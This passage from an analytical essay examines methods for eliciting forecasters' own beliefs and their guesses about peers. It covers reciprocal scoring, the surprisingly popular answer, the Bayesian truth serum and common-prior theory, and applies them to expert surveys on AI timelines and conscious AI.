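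Organisers who want careful answers about 2050 have to pay forecasters before the outcomes are known. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to do this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They divide good forecasters into two groups that do not communicate, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median answer.

Forecasters therefore do best by giving the same answer as the others, whether or not it is true. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They would win if they all said 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The researchers rule out the low-effort answers by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work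 to lead to the same answer. They call this last assumption a common prior.

That assumption is in doubt for AI timelines. Ruth and Henrik can both work hard and still arrive at different years, 2030 for her and 2050 for him. Under reciprocal scoring, Ruth should submit 2035 and Henrik 2045, because those are their guesses about their peers. An organiser who mistook these answers for their own forecasts would see ten years of disagreement instead of twenty. If Ruth thought everybody shared her view, she would submit 2030, so strong projection can make the submitted answers a better guide to people's own forecasts.

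This problem doesn't arise in the paper's formal model, where each forecaster has only a private signal, with no long-run prior or public signal. So ω is 0 and δ is 1 in the earlier notation, and each forecaster's best estimate of the truth is also their best guess about the average.

Karger and colleagues note that a forecaster with private evidence, such as an untranslated article, should ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. They propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But no outsider can find the experiments inside Ines's company, and a larger team doesn't reveal anyone's prior.

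In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Some could win $100 for forecasts close to the truth, and others for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had a lottery instead. The scores below are medians, and lower is better.

| What won the prize | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range of estimates |
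|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central estimates, chance could explain the difference between the first two groups. For the whole range, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse, though still better than the lottery. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence about long-range forecasts, because a forecaster's long-run prior has little influence on forecasts of next month's oil price.

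For a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American Covid-19 deaths with and without 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly by how many lives each would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but the country had nearly three times as many by the end of September.

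In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The teams spent their first four days working without seeing anyone else's forecasts. A tournament about AI could use such a stage to record people's own forecasts before paying them to predict each other's.

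In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios that are hard to score objectively. The method suits these scenarios if the organisers want a considered group forecast and don't need to know how much the members disagree.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outvoted. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, so the rule selects "no", the correct answer.

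Suppose a survey asks experts whether AI will reach a milestone before 2035. Sixty per cent say yes, but on average the experts predict that 75% will. "No" gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule selects "no".

A simple case shows why this can be right. All the experts start out thinking that an early date (before 2035) and a late one are equally likely. They also agree that if the date is early, nobody will find a decisive obstacle and everyone will say yes, and that if it is late, 40% will find such an obstacle in their own work.

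The date is in fact late, and 40% have found an obstacle. They say no, and they correctly expect 60% to say yes. The others have found nothing, which raises their probability of an early date from 50% to 62.5%. They say yes, and they expect a "yes" vote of

0.625 × 100% + 0.375 × 60% = 85%

The average guess is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60%, or 75%. The rule has found evidence that only a minority had.

Private priors can produce exactly the same answers even when nobody has hidden evidence. Suppose all the experts have read the same material, and 60% say yes and 40% say no only because their priors differ. Each expert estimates the share of yes votes by mixing their own answer (100% for yes, 0% for no) with their impression of the field.

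| Why people answer as they do | Guess of those who say yes | Guess of those who say no | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden evidence, common prior | 85% | 60% | 75% |
| Private priors, everyone has the impression that 80% say yes, own-prior weight 0.25 | 85% | 60% | 75% |
| Private priors, everyone has the correct impression of 60%, own-prior weight 0.625 for those who say yes and 0 for those who say no | 85% | 60% | 75% |

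The rule selects "no" in all three rows, but this choice is justified only in the first. In the second, people who forecast early dates may write more articles, so everyone overestimates how many of them there are. In the third, only the people who forecast early dates put weight on their own view.

If the average impression were correct and everyone gave their own prior the same weight, the guesses that were too high and too low would cancel out and average 60%, leaving no gap. In the second row, a higher weight would shrink the gap, since the average guess falls from 80% at a weight of 0 to 60% at a weight of 1. So a gap between votes and predictions doesn't measure projection, and projection can occur without a gap.

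For their rule, Prelec and colleagues explicitly assume that respondents share a prior, which represents evidence known to all of them, and differ only in their private evidence. They also prove that votes and statements of confidence alone can't identify the right answer, even when respondents reason perfectly, so asking the experts how sure they are would not replace the question about peers.

The rule works well under suitable conditions. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals, where a few people often know the answer for certain, and 14% for general knowledge. All of these questions already had answers when they were asked. For forecasts, the researchers recommend asking what is more likely "given current evidence", because the rule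 cannot reveal information that no respondent has.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Someone who wants "no" to win could dishonestly predict a low "no" vote. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec had proposed in 2004. It pays people for accurate predictions of the vote, and it also gives each answer a score:

answer score = log(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

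In the survey above, "yes" scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, and "no" scores log(0.40/0.25), or +0.47. (These are natural logarithms, and simple averages of the predictions.)

Honesty is the best strategy because a person's own answer is evidence about others, as in the urn example. Someone who draws a blue chip estimates a blue share of 67%, but should expect an average estimate of only 0.67 × 67% + 0.33 × 33%, or 56%, because people who draw red will say 33%. That person should therefore expect blue to be more common than people predict. Anyone who generalises reasonably from their own answer should likewise expect that answer to be more common than people predict, and so should give it honestly.

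With private priors, an honest answer may not have the highest expected score. Suppose Henrik's honest answer is no, because of a prior he knows is unusual. He expects 70% of his peers to say yes and thinks they will predict 60% on average. He then expects "yes" to score about +0.15 and "no" about −0.29, so lying would give him a higher expected score. The scheme's assumptions rule out this combination of beliefs. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the scheme collects both a respondent's own answer and a guess about others. But a researcher can take the own answer at face value only if those assumptions roughly hold or if respondents don't calculate their expected scores this way.

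### Combining forecasts with guesses about the average

More recent methods use probabilities or quantities instead of votes. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) ask people for their own probabilities and ask some of them what they expect the average to be.

In the hidden-evidence case, forecasters who say yes give an early date a probability of 62.5% and the others give it 0%, for an average of 37.5%. The first group expects the average to be about 53%, and the second expects 37.5%. If we plot each group's expected average against its own probability, the line through the two points gives 37.5% for someone certain of a late date and 62.5% for someone certain of an early one. These are the averages the field would have if the date were late or early, respectively. The actual average is 37.5%, so the date is late.

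This is the same kind of line that could not identify projection. Its ends have this meaning only if people's probabilities differ because their evidence differs. If their priors differ instead, a person who is certain of an early date knows no more than anyone else about what the field would believe if that date were correct.

The method works despite individual mistakes as long as the field as a whole is not too far off. It also needs enough independent evidence, which Chen and colleagues warn is a poor assumption when everybody relies on the same few news sources. People who forecast AI mostly read the same model releases and test scores. In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, on the prices of NFTs (digital collectibles), the method did better than both majority voting and the surprisingly popular answer.

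For quantities such as dates, Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, describes a family of methods that correct for shared evidence. An ordinary average counts public evidence too heavily, because every respondent has already included it. The model without priors shows how guesses about peers can correct this. If E is the average own estimate and G the average guess about it, then

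m = E + (E − G)/δ

The formula, which comes from rearranging the model's equations, requires a value for δ. With an average estimate of 2037, an average guess of 2038.5 and a δ of 0.5, it gives 2034, the date the private evidence indicates. But the average guess could also be too late because everyone overestimates how sceptical the field is, in which case the correction would move the forecast three years earlier without any evidence for the change.

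Kong calculates how much guesses about peers can help when two forecasters share a prior and have independent evidence about a yes-or-no event. Without the guesses, every rule for combining their forecasts can miss the ideal forecast by at least 15 percentage points in the worst case. With them, the best rule Kong found misses by about 5. (The paper gives squared errors.)

### Higher levels of belief and the common prior

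All these methods would be safer to use if organisers could test for a common prior. In theory they can, by asking about higher levels of belief. The average answers in the hidden-evidence case would be:

| Question about the chance of an early date | Average answer |
|---|---|
| What is your own forecast? | 37.5% |
| What is the average forecast? | 46.9% |
| What is the average guess about the average forecast? | 49.2% |
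| What is the average guess about that guess? | 49.8% |

The answers approach 50%, the prior that everyone started from, because private evidence loses weight at each level. Samet (1998), in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, proved a general version for chains of expectations, such as what Ruth expects Henrik to expect Ruth to expect. If the members of a group share a prior, all such chains converge to the expectation under that prior. Conversely, if it is common knowledge that all the chains converge to the same number for each quantity, the members have a common prior. Hellman (2011), in *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors*, extended the result from finite models to a class of infinite ones.

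*Higher Order Expectations* (Golub and Morris, 2018) explains that when priors differ, each chain of expectations about expectations still settles on a number, but the number depends on the order of the people in the chain. Suppose Ruth gives an early date 80% and Henrik gives it 20%, they have the same evidence, and each knows the other's forecast. Henrik expects Ruth to say 80%, Ruth expects him to expect that, and the chain stays at 80%. The chain that begins with Henrik's forecast stays at 20%. The difference between the two limits shows that Ruth and Henrik have no common prior.

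Researchers cannot run this test with a survey, partly because they can only ask about a limited number of levels. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that in finite models where everyone considers the same outcomes possible, beliefs at any finite number of levels are compatible with some common prior. Even if Ruth and Henrik answered ten levels of questions with only 80% and 20%, a theorist could construct a common prior that fits every answer.

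The usual survey question, "What does the average respondent expect?", is another obstacle because it gives only one kind of chain. Golub and Morris (2020) show in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* that chains of averages can converge to a single number even when priors differ, for example to a weighted average of known priors, with weights that depend on whose views each person attends to. Convergence in such a survey would therefore not show that respondents share a prior. To test for that, the organisers would have to ask about particular groups in different orders, such as what academics think company researchers expect academics to say, and the reverse.

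People's answers are also probably too imprecise to distinguish the third and fourth levels in the table, which differ by about half a percentage point, since many respondents round to the nearest five or ten. Few people can follow such a question anyway. In the number game with New Zealand managers, more than half reasoned at the two lowest levels. Kong calls the second level, a plain guess about peers, the most practical one.

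### Markets, displayed forecasts and single questions

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes another theoretical test for a common prior. People lack a common prior exactly when there is some bet that each of them expects to make money on, given what they privately know. For example, a contract might cost 60 cents and pay $1 if AI reaches the milestone before 2035. Ruth, who puts the chance at 80%, expects to make 20 cents by buying it, and Henrik, who puts it at 20%, expects to make 40 cents by selling it to her.

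Prediction markets offer contracts on AI milestones, but people may also trade on what they expect other traders to do, as some stock market investors do. The price then reflects traders' beliefs about the milestone and about each other, and how much money each has to spend. It can be a good forecast without revealing what any one trader believes. Markets also need somebody to eventually establish the outcome. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, says a big advantage of using the surprisingly popular answer is that the organisers never have to learn the truth.

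Some forecasting platforms show users the community's forecast before they enter their own. Suppose the five panel members whose dates for paid work ran from 2030 to 2050 all saw the average of 2040 and moved their dates halfway towards it. The average would stay the same, but the dates would now run from 2035 to 2045, and their standard deviation would fall from 7.1 years to about 3.5. Each member may have good reason to move, but an analyst who doesn't know how far they moved can't recover their original dates. The platform can avoid this problem by recording each user's forecast before showing them the community's.

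Even a survey that asks only for people's own forecasts can mix the two kinds of belief, because respondents may have read other forecasts before they took part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers. If some researchers in such a survey adopt a date from a well-known report, their own forecasts also reflect a belief about whom to trust. Twenty people who repeat one report's date count as twenty opinions in the average, though they add little evidence beyond the report.

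*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to say whose views they rely on and to ask others how they arrived at theirs. One of its sample answers is partly independent and partly borrowed. In it, a person puts their own numbers into someone else's model after half an hour's thought and gets a median of 2030.

In October 2022, 91 users of the forum and its sister site LessWrong reported whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any other. Anyone could take part, and respondents may have liked to claim independent views. The results show that deference was common enough in that community at the time to matter, but we can't infer from them who influences forecasters now.

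The methods in this table can be the right choice for producing a good aggregate forecast, even where they do not separate the two kinds of belief.

| Method | What people report | Are the two beliefs separable? | Assumption needed to recover people's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | A prediction of another group's median | No | Careful forecasters expect each other to reach the same answer |
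| Bayesian truth serum | Own answer and predicted votes | Yes, if the answers are honest | A common prior, so that honesty pays |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Own answer and predicted votes | Yes, but the reason for a gap between them is not | Honest answers; selecting the right answer also needs a common prior |
| Combining forecasts with guesses about the average | Own forecast and expected average | Yes, but the reason for a gap between them is not | Honest answers; the correction also needs a common prior and enough independent evidence |
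| Prediction market | Trades at a price | No | People trade only on their own beliefs about the event |
| Platform that displays the community forecast | A forecast made after seeing others' | Only if it records an earlier forecast | Users ignore the display, or the analyst knows how far they moved |
| Survey with one question | Own forecast | No | Respondents do not defer, or say how much they do |

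## What AI surveys have found about beliefs about peers' forecasts

A few AI surveys have asked respondents for their own views and for guesses about other people's. Such a survey might find that the average guess was wrong, that people who gave early dates also expected early dates from others, or that people gave their own priors more weight than the evidence justified. Each finding needs different evidence, because an error shared across the field can make the average guess wrong even if nobody projects their own views onto others, and projection in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

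The surveys described here found several cases where people's average guess about their peers' forecasts was wrong. The published averages don't establish that people projected their own views onto their peers, and projection was probably not the main cause of the largest errors.

### Researchers' guesses about conscious AI

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults. Respondents estimated when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. About half gave the chance that such a system would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The others gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents then guessed the researchers' median answer and the public's median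 answer to the middle question, either the chance by 2034 or the 50% year.

| Who guessed, and about whom | Chance by 2034: actual median | Average guess | Median guess | 50% year: actual median | Average guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers about researchers | 25% | 44% | 50% | 2050 | 2074 | 2050 |
| Researchers about the public | 30% | 53% | 50% | 2050 | 2067 | 2040 |
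| The public about researchers | 25% | 48% | 50% | 2050 | 2076 | 2035 |
| The public about the public | 30% | 44% | 40% | 2050 | 2118 | 2050 |

Researchers who guessed a percentage thought their colleagues expected conscious AI sooner than those colleagues actually did. Among those who guessed a year, the average guess was 24 years too late. Someone who saw only the first result could therefore conclude that AI researchers overestimate their colleagues' optimism about conscious AI, while someone who saw only the second could conclude that they underestimate it.

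Much of this reversal comes from using averages, because a percentage cannot go above 100 but a guessed year can be centuries away. If one person guesses 3000 instead of 2050, the average of 248 guesses rises by almost four years. The median guess was almost exactly right.

But the medians also depend on the format. If a group's median chance for conscious AI by 2034 is 50% or more, at least half of its members think it is at least as likely as not by then, so the group's median 50% year is 2034 or earlier. At least half of the researchers guessed 50% or more for their colleagues when they gave a percentage, but only about a quarter guessed 2034 or earlier when they gave a year.

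The format had less effect on people's own forecasts. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the years at which the curves reached 50%. People may have written 50% for their peers because they did not know what to say, and no year is as obvious a way to show that. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the format or the topic caused the errors.

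### How much of the error projection could explain

Projection could explain less than half of the 19-point error in researchers' guesses about their colleagues' answers for 2034, unless people with high forecasts projected more than people with low ones. The researchers' own answers had a median of 25% but an average of 34%, because some gave very high chances. The average guess about colleagues would have been 25% if everyone had known the true median and ignored their own view, and 34% if everyone had repeated their own answer. If they all gave their own answers the same weight and their impressions of the field were right on average, the average guess would fall between these figures. It was 44%, so at least ten of the 19 points came from something else, such as a false impression that many researchers shared.

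The answers in years seem to give a different result. Researchers' own 50% years had a median of 2050 and an average of 2101. If their impressions of the field were accurate, an own-prior weight of 0.48 would produce their average guess of 2074. In the percentage format, the weight would have to be 2.1 to produce the average guess, more than twice the maximum. The same population cannot have both weights, so 0.48 does not measure how researchers guess. A handful of very late answers could also change it substantially.

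The results do contain one sign that respondents distinguished between the groups. Researchers and the public gave similar forecasts, but each group expected the other to forecast conscious AI sooner than its own members would. The averages are compatible with at least two explanations. People may have given their own forecasts more weight when guessing about their own group, which would be sensible because one researcher's view is better evidence about researchers than about the public. Or researchers may think the public is easily impressed by chatbots, while the public may think researchers know something it doesn't.

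Respondents guessed what AI researchers in general would say, but their guesses were scored against the answers of the 6% of invited researchers who took part, so it is also uncertain how wrong the guesses were. The invitations did not reveal that the survey was about consciousness, which should have limited how many people took part because they had strong views on it.

### Guesses by experts on digital minds

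For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March of that year. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which includes simulated brains as well as AI systems. They counted only systems whose lives could go at least roughly as well or as badly as a human's. The experts' median estimate of the chance that a digital mind would exist by 2040 was 40%.

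Caviola and Saad asked respondents to guess the median answer of other experts in their own field, not that 40% figure. They based respondents' pay partly on the accuracy of these guesses.

| Field | People | Actual median | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 35% | 33% |
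| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 15% | 30% |

The experts in AI research and policy guessed 18 points too low, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The forecasters guessed 15 points too high, but seven people are too few for a useful test. For digital minds researchers, the difference was not statistically significant.

The actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%, while the average guesses were all between 30% and 42%. If everybody had projected their own forecast, each field's average guess would have been close to its members' average forecast, and the guesses would probably have differed between fields about as much as the forecasts did. Strong projection would therefore probably have made the AI experts and the forecasters more accurate. Individuals may still have leaned towards their own views, but this does not explain why their fields' average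 guesses were wrong.

Caviola and Saad suggest that respondents, like Ines, may have thought they had special information that made them more confident than their peers. Respondents may also have thought their peers were too cautious, or they may have rarely heard short timelines because people are reluctant to express them in professional settings.

Another possible reason is that respondents did not allow enough for how the sample was recruited. Caviola and Saad found participants partly through research groups and communities that take digital minds seriously. Two respondents did mention self-selection. One expected it to lead to high estimates from digital minds experts. The other expected social scientists to be too sceptical, but thought the less sceptical ones would be more likely to take the survey.

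Respondents also described how their views differed from other people's. Some considered themselves more sympathetic than others to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. One person expected to agree with others in the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) but to differ greatly from the typical person in a rich country. At least some respondents therefore knew that other people start from different assumptions, though these answers don't show whether they allowed for this correctly.

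### Accuracy about peers does not measure projection

Caviola and Saad also tested whether people who guessed their peers' answers well had different views about digital minds. They scored each person's accuracy on two guesses, one about timing and one about how many citizens would believe in digital minds, and correlated the score with about 50 other answers. Four of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

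The clearest pattern was that people who guessed their peers' forecasts more accurately tended to expect digital minds to multiply faster once the first one existed. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.37 with the expected time until digital minds' total capacity for welfare matched that of a trillion humans. Its correlation with the probability people themselves gave to a digital mind existing by 2040 was only 0.10.

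This low correlation is not evidence against projection. Suppose three experts give chances of 10%, 40% and 70%, the true median is 40%, and each guesses that the median equals their own forecast. Their errors are 30, 0 and 30 points. All three project completely, but their forecasts don't correlate with their accuracy because the expert at 10% is as wrong as the expert at 70%. To test for projection, we would have to compare the forecasts with the guesses themselves, but the published table of correlations uses only the accuracy scores.

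Caviola and Saad point out that the experts who guessed their peers' forecasts well may also have been good at working out who was taking part. That skill would be little evidence that their own forecasts of digital minds were better than other people's.

### Conscious AI and capable AI

Both surveys asked about consciousness, and forecasting conscious AI is different from forecasting capable AI. Dreksler and colleagues asked when AI would more likely than not have various mental capacities, and offered 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never" as answers. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

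| AI researchers' answers | Intelligence | Subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Already in 2024 | 40% | 17% |
| By 2034, including those who said 2024 | 88% | 59% |
| Never | 0.5% | 12% |

The experts on digital minds also treated the two separately, giving a median chance of 27.5% that the first digital mind would arrive before AGI (AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks).

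Someone's prior about conscious AI may depend on whether they think a mind needs a biological body. For a forecast about capable AI, it matters more whether they think today's methods will keep improving. Researchers may have heard their colleagues discuss AI capabilities many times and consciousness hardly ever. If so, they would have a less accurate impression of the field's views on consciousness, and it would be reasonable to rely more on their own priors when estimating those views. The errors in these two surveys may therefore differ in size, or even direction, from errors about when AI will be able to do most paid work.

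Forecasts vary with even small changes to the definition of consciousness. The researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 survey gave a median chance of 70% that AI would have subjective experience by 2100, but a median of 40% when asked about AI that can experience pain and suffering. Respondents who interpreted the question differently could therefore misjudge each other's forecasts even if they knew each other's priors.

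### An older survey about whether scaling is enough

An earlier survey covered priors more relevant to capable AI, although it asked for opinions rather than dates. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models, in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It analysed answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then estimated the share of researchers who would agree by choosing one of five ranges, such as 40–60%.

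| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Keeping authors anonymous during review is worth restrictions on sharing papers | 63% | 51% |
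| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The statement about scaling is close to Ruth's prior, which Henrik rejects. In the 2022 survey, most NLP researchers also rejected the statement but believed that nearly half of their colleagues agreed with it. They overestimated agreement by 30 percentage points, the largest error in the survey.

Projection could account for less than half of the gap between the true figure of 17% and the average guess of 47%. If everyone who agreed with the statement had guessed that all their colleagues did too, and everyone else had guessed 17%, the average guess would have been only 31%. For it to reach 47%, people who did not agree must have guessed at least 36% on average, so they also overestimated support for a view they did not share.

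In the model of how forecasters guess the average prior, errors in people's impressions of the field cancel out, but in this survey they did not, perhaps because researchers had heard so much about the progress of ever-larger models. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect the community's views. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter, where a few people can make a view seem common.

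Respondents guessed their peers' views more accurately on the two statements explicitly about AGI. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work was a significant step towards it. Respondents predicted similar splits. But the average guess was close to 50% for all five statements in the table, although the true figures ranged from 17% to 67%. When people don't know what their colleagues think, their guesses may average about 50%, which will look accurate whenever the field happens to be evenly split. The AGI results are therefore weak evidence that researchers knew their colleagues' views on AGI.

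People's confidence did not help identify who guessed accurately. Those who were completely confident in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, while those who were only slightly confident, the most accurate group, missed by 18.5.

Some of these errors may come from who answered the survey. Someone who correctly guessed the view of the whole field could still have been wrong about the respondents. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the people who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Most respondents worked at universities, and 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry.

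The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted its own later judgements, but it has not made those judgements yet, so nobody can score the predictions.

### What the individual answers could show

To test whether people who forecast early dates also expect them from others, researchers need each person's own forecast and their guess about their peers' forecasts. Caviola and Saad have published their data and analysis scripts, so others can look for this link. They would have to analyze each field separately, because differences between fields would look like projection in the combined data. Digital minds researchers gave higher forecasts than philosophers and also guessed higher medians for their peers, whose actual median was higher too.

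The groups are also small. In a group of 18, a correlation of 0.68, like the one among the New Zealand managers, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.9.

The 2024 survey of AI researchers is large enough for a better test. With the 265 researchers who gave usable percentages, the interval around a correlation of 0.68 would run only from 0.61 to 0.74. Dreksler and colleagues tested only whether the average guesses matched the actual medians, but they promise to release the individual answers once a journal has published the paper.

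From the published figures, we can calculate how high the correlation between researchers' own forecasts and their guesses about colleagues would have to be to suggest projection. The chances that researchers gave for 2034 had a standard deviation of 31.7 points, and their guesses about colleagues had one of 26.1. If we apply the method from the worked estimate of ω′, treating each person's forecast for 2034 as if it reflected only their prior, the weight on people's own views exceeds the reasonable weight only if the correlation is above 0.82.

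| Share of the scatter in guesses that comes from careless answers | Correlation above which the method indicates projection |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Half | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.68 would therefore indicate projection if carelessness caused half of the scatter, but not if it caused none. The individual answers may not show which is true unless some respondents made two guesses at the same figure.

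Another obstacle is that neither survey of conscious AI asked respondents to guess their peers' long-run forecasts. Respondents gave their own chances for 2100, or a 90% year in half of the 2024 survey, but guessed their peers' answers only for 2034, 2040 or the 50% year. A repeat of either survey could fill this gap by adding a question about the median answer peers would give for 2100.

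## Whether projection explains lasting disagreement about AI timelines

A better survey might well find that AI researchers project their priors onto their peers. That would help explain why they misjudge each other's forecasts, but not why their own forecasts continue to differ. AI forecasters publish their timelines, read each other's and argue about them for years, so an explanation of lasting disagreement has to hold even when everyone knows that they disagree.

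### Why disagreement should end once people talk

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

One of Aumann's examples, with an AI milestone added, shows how people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Four cases are equally likely. AI reaches the milestone early in cases 1 and 4, and late in cases 2 and 3. Ruth learns whether the true case is among the first two or the last two. Either way, one of her two remaining cases is early, so she says 50%. Henrik learns only whether case 4 is true.

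Suppose the true case is 1. Henrik rules out case 4, which leaves three cases, one of them early, so he says 33%. Each can work out the other's probability. But Henrik cannot rule out case 3, and in case 3 Ruth would not know whether he had ruled out case 4. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

The difference disappears if Ruth and Henrik keep announcing their numbers at the same time. Ruth learns from Henrik's 33% that case 4 is false. If case 3 were true, she would now know it and would say 0% in the second round. She repeats 50%, while Henrik repeats 33%. Her answer lets Henrik rule out case 3, so he moves to 50% in the third round and they agree.

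*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two people with a common prior who repeatedly tell each other their estimates. It shows that they can repeat conflicting estimates for any finite number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. In rare cases, they settle on a different estimate from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly.

People should come to agree even when they don't know how much evidence supports each other's estimates. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss a coin that may be biased, and neither knows how many tosses the other has made. One gets three heads in four tosses and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 67%, while the other gets one head in four and puts it at 33%. Either estimate could also have come from a single toss, so each person may at first trust their own tosses more. If they keep exchanging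 revised estimates, they still end up with the same estimate.

AI forecasters have exchanged forecasts for years without agreeing, so at least one condition of Aumann's agreement theorem must fail for them. Either their priors differ, or they don't trust each other's reasoning. Aumann pointed out that methods in which experts revise their estimates until they agree, such as the Delphi technique, make sense only if the experts disagree because they have different information.

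### Exchange when priors are private

In Sethi and Yildiz's model, people have different priors and different evidence. Everyone honestly announces a forecast based on both, revises it after hearing the others, and announces again until the forecasts stop changing.

If forecasters all know each other's priors, they can work out each other's evidence from the first round of forecasts. Any disagreement that remains comes from their priors.

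If priors are private and unrelated, Ruth cannot tell how much of Henrik's late date comes from evidence, so she gives it less weight. More rounds don't help, because the revised forecasts reveal nothing new, and some evidence stays hidden. In a large group where each person holds a small part of the evidence, communication breaks down completely, and people end up about as far apart as their priors.

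If forecasters have private but related priors, perhaps because they trained in the same places, they eventually learn all of each other's evidence. Ruth uses her own prior to guess Henrik's and discounts his forecast accordingly. Henrik sees how much she discounted it, infers what she assumed about his prior, and from that infers her prior. Using one's own prior to guess a peer's is reasonable in this case, and it allows the evidence to spread. But the calculation takes extra rounds and far more statistical skill than most people have.

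Mistaken expectations about a peer's prior can even create disagreement. Sethi and Yildiz give an example, restated here in years. Ruth and Henrik both have a prior of 2040 and evidence that points to 2040, so both announce 2040. But Ruth comes from a group whose priors average 2030, while Henrik's group averages 2050, and neither can see the other's personal prior. Ruth expected Henrik's prior to pull him towards 2050, so when he says 2040, she concludes that he has seen evidence for an early date and moves to 2038. By the same reasoning, Henrik moves to 2042. They now disagree by four years despite having the same prior and the same evidence, and neither of them was projecting. If each had assumed that the other shared their prior, both would have stayed at 2040.

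People can also learn each other's priors over time by hearing their opinions on many questions. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, model people who choose one person to listen to in each period. A listener wants a source who is well informed, but also one whose prior the listener understands. The error in what the listener learns has a variance of

1/π + 1/(π²v)

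where π is the precision of the source's evidence and v is the precision of the listener's belief about the source's prior. Suppose a specialist has a π of 2, but the listener knows little about the specialist's prior, so v is 0.25. The variance is 1.5. A generalist with a π of only 1, but a familiar prior and a v of 10, gives a variance of 1.1 and is the better source.

Each time people listen to someone, they understand that person better and become more likely to listen to them again. If they understand each other well enough at the start, they all end up listening to whoever is best informed. If not, they may settle on a few familiar sources, and the population can split into groups that listen only to their own members. Among AI forecasters, such a split would encourage projection by leaving each group with little evidence about the other's priors. But the groups would already have stopped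 exchanging evidence because they understood their familiar sources better.

### When people dispute what the evidence means

Economists often defend the common prior assumption by arguing that people who see the same informative evidence for long enough should eventually agree, however different their priors were. This holds if they know how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that it can fail if they are even slightly unsure of that relationship.

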